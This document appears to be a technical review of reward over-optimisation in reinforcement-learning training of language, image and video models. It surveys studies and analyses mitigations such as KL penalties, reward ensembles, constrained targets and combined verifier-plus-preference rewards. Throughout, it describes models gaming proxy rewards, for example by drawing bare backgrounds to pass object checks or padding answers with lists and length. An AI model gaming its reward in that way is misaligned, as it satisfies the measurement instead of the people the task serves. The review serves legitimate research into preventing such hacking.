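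Their explanation is that prompts share parameters. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. This kept the rate of verifier errors constant while they varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on all the others, while a rejection makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

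The blank background resembles the wrong answer accepted on every problem in Li and colleagues' experiment, because it passes an object check on practically every prompt. This would help explain why Liang and colleagues saw backgrounds disappear so early in training. The stock template would also be more dangerous than the four-output model suggests if the preference model overrates it on every prompt. Both points are inferences, because Li and colleagues' experiment involved neither pictures nor a preference reward.

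Rare outputs can be safer than the model implies. Ordinary policy-gradient training pushes an output in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so the push on a one-in-a-million template is about a millionth of the push on a common output with the same advantage. A run that draws fewer than a million pictures for the prompt will most likely never see the template. But a generator can also reach it gradually, through pictures that are each a little glossier and more uniform than the last, if each step raises the combined score. The drift towards anime in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* looks more like this than like a sudden discovery. Sudden failures also occur. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed.

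The relative weight of the two rewards also changes during training. As more groups tie on the verifier's score, dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the effective weight of the preference score. In the four-output example, this favors the rich scene more strongly over the blank background, but it also favors the template more strongly over the rich scene. When the verifier's score has stopped changing, the mixture therefore becomes less vulnerable to hacking of the verifier and more vulnerable to hacking of the preference model.

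Most training methods also limit the size of each update by clipping, which ignores further changes once an output's probability has moved too far from its value under the previous policy. Ping and colleagues show that this limit is noisy for image generators because the ratio of new to old probability depends heavily on the random noise in each sample. Clipping therefore holds back some harmless changes and lets some large ones through. They replace it with a limit on the exact KL divergence between the old and new policies. This makes training steadier and, in their experiments, loses less image quality for a similar reward. However, it only limits the distance from the previous policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large $s$.

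## Text generation: early experiments with several imperfect rewards

In the idealised model, quality can improve for a long time during training and then collapse. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers measured this rise and fall in language models and tested whether using several imperfect rewards is safer than using one.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because people have to judge outputs from every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored pairs of answers to written instructions, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion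 parameters. They then trained a language model on a smaller model's score and used the gold model's score as the held-out measure.

They expressed the policy's distance from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d),$$

where the starting policy scores 0, $a$ reflects the early gains and $c$ determines how soon they turn into losses. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its curve was $d\,(a - c\,d)$, with different values of $a$ and $c$.

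Gao and colleagues chose both formulas for their fit to the data, without deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when tested up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### When quality peaks

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^{*}=e^{a/c-1}$. At a distance of $x\,d^{*}$, the policy's gain is $x(1-\log x)$ times its maximum, for every $a$ and $c$.

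| Distance relative to the peak | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gain | 85% | 100% | 89% | 61% | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and the table also describes training time. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would still have 89% of its peak gain at step 1,500, and would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700. Someone who stopped at step 1,500 could easily miss that over-optimisation had begun. Finding no hacking in one run is therefore weak evidence that a run twice as long would also be free of it.

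Larger preference models delayed the onset of the decline. As they grew, $a$ stayed about the same and $c$ fell smoothly, which raised $a/c$. The distance to the peak grows exponentially with this ratio, so raising it by 1 multiplies the distance by about 2.7. More preference data also helped, although preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The peak comes at a finite distance for any positive $c$, so a better preference model delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

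Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error behind these curves. If a preference score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of each gain in the score would come from the noise (half, if quality and noise had equal variance), but quality would never fall. They attribute the observed fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the preference data, such as answers far longer than any the preference model was trained on.

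The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. It let the policy reach a higher training reward at a given distance, but the gold score at that distance stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. The idealised model predicts this, because a penalised run ends at a policy that an unpenalised run passes through. The penalty did help in the Flow-GRPO image experiments, where the penalised run reached the same GenEval score as the unpenalised one without losing image quality. One possible reason is that an object check has a maximum score, whereas a preference score can keep rising. Once nearly every picture passes the check, the penalty can pull the policy back towards the reference model with little loss of reward. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

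They used the curve to estimate the effect of training a new preference model at intervals. If $a$ and $c$ stay constant and distances add up, dividing the run into $k$ equal stages raises the final gold score by $c\,d\log k$ and moves the peak $k$ times further out. They did not test the formula, which they expect to fail when the stages are too short.

Later work has confirmed the basic pattern of a rise followed by a fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters and a smaller one of 1.3 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found it in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

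### Two rewards, two limits

DeepMind trained its dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on the sum of a preference score and a rule-following score. It normalised both scores with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them, and it gave badly formatted statements a large negative reward. Normalising balances the two rewards, but it does not show when either has stopped being useful.

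Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for that point in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. One was METEOR, a formula that compares the model's line with the real one by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was an intent score, based on a trained classifier that sorts lines into types such as "inform" or "question". The score was 1 if the model's line had the same type as the real one. METEOR resembles a verifiable reward because a fixed formula computes it. The intent score is learned, but it does not measure preference.

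The researchers approximated true quality by averaging three other measures of overlap with the real line and three measures of diversity and length. They chose this average because it showed over-optimisation on both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a method for stopping at the right point, but not whether people would like the results.

To find each reward's limit, they trained on that reward alone without a KL penalty. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the data from all these runs, with quality as a function of the METEOR and intent scores. Quality on the surface was highest at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the limits they had found for each reward separately.

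A made-up formula shows why the limits depend on each other. Suppose quality is $2m+2i-m^2-i^2-mi$, where $m$ and $i$ are the two scores and the last term lowers quality when both are high. With $i$ fixed at 0, the best $m$ is 1. With $i$ at 2/3, the best $m$ is also 2/3, and quality is at its overall maximum. Training on $m$ alone with $i$ at 0 would therefore put the limit for $m$ too high. In real training, the other score also moves because the two rewards are correlated, so a single-reward run covers only one path through the possible pairs of scores and may miss the best pair.

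### Holding a reward at its limit

With a fixed weight, a reward keeps influencing the policy after it has stopped being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues turned the limits into constraints instead. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while its average scores meet both limits exactly. Training works with the expression

$$L = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big),$$

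where $J_i$ is the policy's average score on reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is that reward's limit. The weight $\mu_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts along with the policy. While METEOR is below 0.23, its multiplier rises and the policy gets more credit for word overlap. Once METEOR exceeds 0.23, the multiplier falls. It can become negative, and then training pushes METEOR back down.

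A second version required each score to reach at least its limit. Its multipliers could fall to zero but not below, so it stopped rewarding increases past the limit but did not penalise them. The intent score kept rising past its limit in these runs, which may explain why they ended slightly worse than runs with exact targets.

In the giraffe example, average targets of 0.83 for the object check and 0.55 for the preference score would keep the policy where the mixed run was at $s=10$, with 84% rich scenes. That policy is the closest to the starting policy among all those with the same averages, so longer training would not move it. The targets have to be right, though, because a preference target above 0.6 would force the policy to draw stock templates, the only outputs that score that high.

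Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights and a KL penalty. The experiment showed the same sensitivity to the limits. Raising them by 10% made quality worse, because the policy over-optimised the two rewards to reach them. Lowering them by 10% gave faster early progress but a lower plateau. The joint limits from the surface also worked better than the separate ones. A third version, which maximised the two rewards up to their limits, did worse, and its multipliers oscillated.

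Moskovitz and colleagues tuned their settings for runs of 128,000 steps, then also trained for three times that long. The run with exact targets stayed more stable than the run with fixed weights. This is the most relevant result for long training, though it comes from three random seeds and one pair of rewards.

Finding the limits took 10 training runs, each lasting 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. For a fair comparison, the researchers also used 10 runs to tune the weights of the fixed-weight method. They then tried to find the limits in a single run of about 20 hours, repeatedly measuring quality and adjusting the targets. This worked well, but the range of achievable targets was small, and the search may have started near a good pair.

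The larger drawback is that every version needs access to the true measure to find the limits, which in practice would mean asking people to rate outputs during training. With those ratings, one could also simply stop a run when they fall. Constraints improve on early stopping when the rewards reach their limits at different times, because no single stopping point suits both.

Later researchers have made only limited use of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it as a baseline with a single learned reward. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the equation but fixes the multipliers in advance. Fixed multipliers are ordinary weights, so they do not fall when a component passes its limit.

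### Several preference models in place of one

An ensemble of several preference models for the same task guards against over-optimisation without measuring true quality during training. It relies on the models making different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The following invented scores show how these methods differ.

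| Case | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One is badly wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All five are wrong | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean gives the first two cases the same score, while the other two rules give a higher score to the output on which the models agree. None of the three rules helps in the last case.

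Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold model in place of people, but in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Under this sampling method, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance led to no over-optimisation, but taking its mean did when the labels were noisy.

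Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it over the 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of quality. A single preference model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced quality. Ensembles and the KL penalty therefore worked better together than either did alone.

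### Errors that every member shares

All five models in that experiment started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. Two of their three tasks used human preference data.

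The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on outputs selected by optimisation. When two models with different pretraining each ranked 16 answers, their top-ranked answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's top-ranked answers.

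Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better. In one summarisation test with best-of-$n$ sampling, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original policy's summary in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared their pretraining, and 90% when they didn't. Whether the ensemble's scores were combined by mean, median or a penalty for disagreement mattered less, though taking the minimum generally did worse. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single models and least with the more diverse ensembles. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more hacking than the larger reward model did, so a held-out measure trained on the same data can underestimate hacking.

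Even the diverse ensembles failed to prevent hacks that every member rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. On the third task, where the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

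Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between models is a good sign of uncertainty near their training data but a poor one far from it, where all the models may extend the same pattern in the same direction. For instance, if lists were slightly more popular in the data, all five models might wrongly give a high score to an answer made entirely of lists, and the ensemble would be confident in that score because they agreed.

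This limits the encouraging result of Coste and colleagues to errors on which the ensemble members disagree. It also suggests caution about ensembles that use less compute, such as the one in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, which puts three scoring heads on one model. That design reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward, but the heads share most of their parameters and probably many of their errors. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) replaces the small ensemble with a reward model chosen adversarially, to make the policy do well even in a bad case. Eisenstein and colleagues object that worst-case methods like this account for the limited number of comparisons but not for what the models learned in pretraining.

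### Why a verifier is a different kind of second opinion

A verifier and a preference model differ from each other far more than two preference models trained with different random seeds do. A verifier typically errs by giving a good output and a bad one the same score, while a preference model typically errs by ranking the bad one higher, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes.

The summarisation experiments suggest how combining different kinds of reward could help. Training for factual consistency made summaries too short, and training for general quality made them too long. Adding more factuality models changed little because all five favoured short summaries. A reward for general quality would have favoured longer ones, so adding it may help more than adding another factuality model. However, Eisenstein and colleagues did not train on both together, and their factuality reward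 was a learned classifier rather than a verifiable reward.

However, a verifier corrects only those errors of the preference model that also fail the verifier's check. An automatic colour test, for example, would reject the colour image that HPSv3 preferred for a black-and-white prompt, but the object check does nothing against the stock template in the giraffe example. Pairing a verifier with one preference model provides only one score for style, whereas using five preference models provides five.

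Adding the scores also gives less protection than taking the minimum, because a high preference score can make up for a failed check. The minimum makes sense for an ensemble because its members estimate the same quantity. Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make their scores comparable by adding a term that pulled each pair's scores towards zero. A verifier and a preference model have no common scale. Counting the preference score only for outputs that pass the check comes closer to taking the minimum.

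Rewards of different kinds can still share errors. An object detector and a preference model for images are both trained vision models, so they may misread the same unusual picture. A unit test is not trained, so it does not share this source of error with a preference model. But even a perfectly reliable check can miss some hacks. A mathematics checker would also have accepted the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment if the final answers were correct.

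## Image generation: an object check trained together with a human preference score

An object check and a preference score make very different mistakes on images, so combining them is more promising than adding another preference model. Liang and colleagues tested the combination and make the most direct claim about its effect. They report that adding a human preference score delays the hacking of GenEval and makes it milder but does not eliminate it. They recommend stopping early even with the combined reward, because shortcuts can still take over if training runs long enough.

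### A critic for unfinished pictures

The method itself addresses a different problem, which is to find out which denoising steps made a picture good or bad. GRPO gives every step of a picture the same advantage, because the reward comes only at the end. Liang and colleagues train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the unfinished picture. If $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $y$ is the prompt, the advantage of that step is

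$$A_t = R - V(z_t,t,y),$$

where $R$ is the reward the picture finally receives and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.9 halfway through, and the finished picture then fails the object check. The first step gets an advantage of −0.5 and the halfway step gets −0.9, so most of the blame falls on the steps that spoiled a promising picture.

Earlier critics evaluated a decoded version of the unfinished image. Early in generation, this version is blurry and unlike the images used to train vision models such as CLIP. The new critic works on the latent, the compressed form of the image that the generator uses. It starts as a copy of the generator, which already handles noisy latents well. Training only the critic for a short warm-up period makes the rest of training more effective. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, 15 warm-up iterations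 raised the final GenEval score from 0.54 to 0.64.

The critic has a separate output, called a value head, for each reward, because a single head would have to predict rewards on very different scales. All the heads share the same internal features. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with separate heads reached 0.499 on GenEval and 0.344 on HPS, compared with 0.424 and 0.314 with a shared head.

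After training, the sampler can use the critic's gradient at each step to adjust the latent slightly in the direction that raises the predicted reward. This is the "guidance" in the paper's title. It raises the scores further without more training, but it also further optimises the same imperfect rewards, and Liang and colleagues do not examine whether it adds to the hacking.

### Scores alone and in the mixture

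Every run lasted 300 iterations of four updates each. The mixture gave equal weight to GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP's score for how well the picture fits the prompt, and each reward supplied a third of the prompts. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.228 |
| Critic, one reward per model | 0.976 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
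| Critic, all three rewards | 0.924 | 0.313 | 0.277 |
| GRPO, one reward per model | 0.962 | 0.360 | 0.301 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 0.771 | 0.339 | 0.280 |

The mixture trained with the critic keeps most of the GenEval gain, so it did not preserve the scenery just by failing to learn the object check.

These scores don't show how much hacking the mixture prevented. Each row marked "one reward per model" combines three models, and the paper gives each model's score only on the reward it was trained on. It therefore omits the GenEval-only model's HPS score, which would have measured the damage from training on GenEval alone. HPS could not serve as a held-out measure for the mixture, because the mixture was trained on it. PickScore could have served as one, but Liang and colleagues report it only for models trained on PickScore.

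The scores before training are low because the researchers switched off classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that compares what the generator would draw with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the same generator starts at 0.63 on GenEval in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, three times as high. Some of the improvement in the table therefore probably replaces what guidance normally provides. Training without guidance still led to a higher final reward, because stronger guidance raised the starting score but made progress slower and less stable.

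### One reward per prompt

Liang and colleagues don't specify in the main text whether both rewards score the same picture, which affects how the mixture can work. The appendix describes a data set where each item has a prompt, a weight, a "reward type" and some metadata. The metadata contain the required number of objects or the colour for GenEval prompts but are empty for preference prompts, so GenEval could not score the preference pictures. Since each item has only one reward type, HPS presumably doesn't score the GenEval pictures either. That would make this per-prompt mixing, although the paper never explicitly rules out that HPS scores every picture.

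If so, the scenery in the mixed run must carry over from the preference prompts, much as accepted wrong answers spread between problems in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

Transfer of this kind may not last. GenEval prompts follow short templates, so they are easy to tell apart from the prompts people write for preference data. A generator that learned the difference could earn a high reward on both by drawing bare scenes for GenEval prompts and rich scenes for the others. This would produce the late hacking that Liang and colleagues describe. Rewording the GenEval prompts and checking whether the rich scenery returns would test this conjecture.

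Per-prompt mixing could also explain why the critic's mixture scored higher on GenEval and lower on HPS than GRPO's. Liang and colleagues leave each reward on its own scale and normalise the advantages once, over the whole batch. At a pass rate of 90%, GenEval's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the HPS scores for a prompt differ by, say, 0.03, the GenEval prompts produce advantages ten times as large, even though the weights are equal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each prompt's group, which gives the two rewards similar influence. The critic's higher GenEval score may therefore partly reflect a heavier effective weight on GenEval rather than a better estimate of each step's contribution.

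### The evidence for a delay

The evidence that the mixture reduces hacking is a set of sample pictures, in which a model trained on GenEval alone produces bare scenes and a model trained on GenEval and HPS produces fuller ones. The difference is easy to see, and one would expect a preference model to have this effect. But the researchers chose the examples, and they describe the second model's rewards as GenEval and HPS, whereas the mixture in their table also includes CLIP.

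The claim that hacking starts later has less support. Showing a delay would require saving both models at regular intervals, rating their pictures for GenEval prompts on a held-out measure, and seeing when the ratings begin to fall. The paper contains no curve of this kind, tests a single set of weights, and reports no ratings by people. No published run supports the claim that shortcuts can still dominate after sufficiently long training either, since all the models stopped at 300 iterations. That claim agrees with the theory for fixed rewards and is plausible as a report of what the researchers saw, but "long" could mean 400 iterations or 4,000.

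Even if measurements showed that the hack appears later in the mixed run, the preference reward might not be the cause, because only a third of the mixture's prompts train on GenEval. If both runs used the same number of pictures per iteration, 300 iterations of the mixture contain as much GenEval training as 100 iterations of the GenEval run. A hack that appears after a fixed amount of GenEval training would then take three times as many iterations to appear in the mixture, even if the preference reward had no effect on it. Comparing the runs at equal GenEval scores instead of equal iterations would separate the two explanations.

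The missing weight sweep also matters, because in the four-output example a small change in the preference weight determines whether the mixture prevents the hack or postpones it. That example assumes both rewards score every picture. Under per-prompt mixing, the share of preference prompts would matter in a similar way, and the experiments used only one share.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

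Liang and colleagues argue for a second reward partly because they found that the KL penalty only delays similar hacking. They don't report the penalty's strength or any scores for the runs behind this claim.

Liu and colleagues do give scores. They set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04 for GenEval and for text, adjusting it to keep the divergence from the original model small and nearly constant. Besides DeQA and ImageReward, they measured quality with an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive a picture is, and with UnifiedReward and PickScore, which predict human preference.

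| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training reward | Aesthetic score | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 3.33 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.94 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 3.51 | 22.37 |
| Text in the picture | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.15 | 21.79 |
| Text in the picture | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 3.42 | 22.44 |

All three measures fall without the penalty. With it, the two preference measures end slightly above their starting values and the aesthetic score falls only a little. Both kinds of run have nearly equal training scores, so these differences contradict the claim that they show similar hacking.

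Liu and colleagues, however, measured quality on DrawBench, a separate collection of varied prompts that the GenEval reward never scored during training. The table therefore shows that the penalty stopped the damage from spreading to other prompts. It provides little evidence about the pictures that earned the reward, such as whether a picture of four giraffes still has a savannah behind it. The paper also shows example pictures in which the penalty preserves quality, but this evidence is qualitative, like that of Liang and colleagues.

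*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later method that also trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, gives some indication of how much the penalty slows training. After 2,000 steps, a run without the penalty had reached a reward of 0.94, while a run with a coefficient of only 0.01 had reached 0.81. The penalised run produced much better pictures at that point, but its reward was lower, so the comparison doesn't show whether its pictures would still be better at an equal reward. Liang and colleagues warn about this situation, in which a run looks safer because it has not yet got as far.

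### Damage that the reward does not explain

*GRPO-Guard* offers evidence that two runs can reach the same reward with different amounts of damage, even without a KL penalty. It concerns clipping, the usual limit on each update, which uses the ratio $\rho$ between the probabilities that the new and the previous policy give to a denoising step. For an image generator,

$$\log\rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}},$$

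where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two policies' predictions for the next picture, $\epsilon$ is the random noise added at that step, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so the ratio tends to be below 1.

This makes clipping one-sided. The lower limit stops some updates that make below-average pictures less likely. The upper limit should stop excessive updates in favour of above-average pictures, but no ratio ever reached it in the measured runs, so clipping did not limit updates towards whatever raised the reward. The fix removes the first term and rescales the second so that both limits work. It also evens out the gradients, which differed about twentyfold between denoising steps.

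The researchers compared the two versions at similar training scores, using the average of three preference models as a "gold" score, on which the original generator scores 1. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text, the gold score ended at 0.88 with ordinary clipping and 0.99 with the correction. With GenEval training, it ended at 0.84 and 0.89. For another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the correction raised the gold score from 0.96 to 1.02 for text and from 0.88 to 1.02 for GenEval. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures for each task also clearly preferred the corrected version's image quality.

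The reward was the same in both versions, so the reward alone cannot explain the extra damage. Some of the damage looks accidental, such as the stripes across the FLUX pictures, which don't make any object easier to detect. Other damage looks like a response to the reward. When the researchers decoded the hacked generator's unfinished pictures, the earliest steps already showed the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, without their surroundings, and later steps failed to add fine detail.

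On GenEval with Stable Diffusion, even the corrected run lost 11% of its gold score. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that better clipping cannot remove hacking that comes from the reward itself. Flow-DPPO's exact limit on each update cannot remove this kind of hacking either.

### A penalty measured in the wrong place

The KL penalty can also fail for a reason unrelated to its strength. Training estimates the divergence on pictures generated by the current policy, comparing the policy's prediction with the reference model's for the same noisy picture at each denoising step. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, point out that the policy may reach noisy pictures on which the reference model has had little training. The reference model's predictions for those pictures are a poor guide, and small differences at every step can still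 add up to a large change in the finished picture.

One test used NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 with a strong penalty of 0.1. The measured KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but noise textures appeared in the videos later. Stable divergence therefore doesn't guarantee stable quality, which weakens the argument that a policy is safe because its KL curve is flat.

To fix this, they measure the distance on data instead. The model is trained to maximise the reward while it continues the ordinary training of an image generator, in which it learns to remove noise from existing pictures. This corresponds to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is averaged over the data rather than over the policy's own pictures. In the four-output example, a policy that draws only blank backgrounds has a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ under the usual penalty, because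 the reference model draws them 10% of the time. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because the data also contain scenes that this policy never draws.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with a suitable transformation of the reward, their method has the same ideal solution as the usual penalty, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the data distribution. Their practical version omits the transformation, so the proof does not strictly apply to the experiments. The proof also implies that a perfect implementation would have the same weakness as the usual penalty, because an output that the reward overrates still gains probability as $\beta$ shrinks.

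They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in images. The original generator supplied the data, so they needed no real photographs. The generator's pictures often misspelled the words but had detailed backgrounds. The researchers chose saved models with similar text accuracy and asked people to compare each one with the data-regularised model. In the table, a negative vote means people preferred the data-regularised pictures.

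| Training | Text accuracy | ImageReward | Net vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 1.13 | – |
| No KL penalty | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| Data regularisation | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The two middle rows are the best available test of the KL dispute, because they have nearly the same text accuracy and include human judgements. The penalty clearly reduced the damage but did not remove it. The comparison is imperfect because the run without the penalty also used the same initial noise for all pictures generated from a prompt, and because people compared each run with a third one rather than with each other. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the penalty only changes how soon the same hacking appears.

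The evidence for longer runs comes from video. After 256 iterations, people preferred the original generator's videos to those of each baseline, including two runs with a KL penalty. Against the original, the baselines won 4% to 8% of comparisons and lost 32% to 84%, while the data-regularised model won 32% and lost 16%. About half of the 15 voters were among the paper's authors, but they voted without knowing which method had made which video.

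The video experiments also used a mixed reward, the average of three learned scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. In the run without a KL penalty, the average for videos made from text alone rose from 0.41 to 0.72, while agreement with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. Large gains in visual quality and motion outweighed this loss. Adding the scores together thus allowed the total reward to rise while one of the qualities it was supposed to protect got worse. With data regularisation, all three scores rose.

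### Preference models that decide where to apply the penalty

He et al. use preference scores to decide which pictures get a KL penalty, rather than adding the scores to the reward. They reason that only pictures with a misleading reward need the penalty. To find them, they calculate an uncertainty for each picture, which is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on two other models, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two models has an uncertainty of 0.65. The penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty.

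The method also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold or a set number of steps has passed, and it gives larger advantages to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows the results on GenEval after 2,000 steps. The first two trained models come from runs that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. HPSv3 and diversity are held-out measures.

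| Training on GenEval | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matches the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoids most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score remains below the original generator's. A good part of the improvement comes from the diversity bonus rather than the selective penalty.

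Dividing by the standard deviation explains little of the hacking here. Without a penalty, a run with the division ended with an HPSv3 score of 6.73, only slightly worse than the 6.91 without the division.

A longer run on text suggests that GARDO, too, slows the damage rather than stopping it. Between steps 600 and 1,400, the training reward, text accuracy, rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while the held-out measures fell: HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, and ImageReward remained above its starting value of 0.83, but this is how over-optimisation begins. Replacing the reference model may contribute, because it loosens the penalty.

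He and colleagues also tried an ordinary mixture of rewards, with weights of 0.8 for text accuracy and 0.1 each for the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and no KL penalty. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO. They show only text accuracy for this run, so it is unclear whether the mixture prevented image quality from declining.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation for training on human feedback. It penalises large gradients instead of distance from an earlier policy, and it needs neither a second reward nor a better reference model.

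### Why the findings on the penalty differ

Liang and colleagues are right in the idealised model, where runs with and without the penalty follow the same path. The clipping experiments in *GRPO-Guard* suggest how real training differs from this model. Some damage to the images raises the reward, such as the loss of scenery that confuses the object detector. Other damage, such as noise and stripes, is a by-product of poorly controlled updates. A KL penalty can remove this second kind of damage with almost no loss of reward, but restoring the scenery lowers the reward unless the detector works equally well on a full scene.

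The two sides also judged different aspects of the images. The largest effect in the Flow-GRPO experiments was on DeQA, which rates distortion, so a clean picture of a giraffe against a white wall would still score well. Liang and colleagues judged composition, style and backgrounds. Both could be correct if the penalty prevents most of the distortion and its spread to other prompts but does much less for the backgrounds of GenEval pictures.

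The missing guidance may matter as well. Liang and colleagues began with a generator that passed the object check only 20% of the time, so the policy had to change much more to reach a given score than one that began at 63%. A penalty strong enough to preserve the original model's behavior would have prevented much of that learning, while a weaker one would have allowed the hack. Their reference model was also worse, so the penalty had less to preserve.

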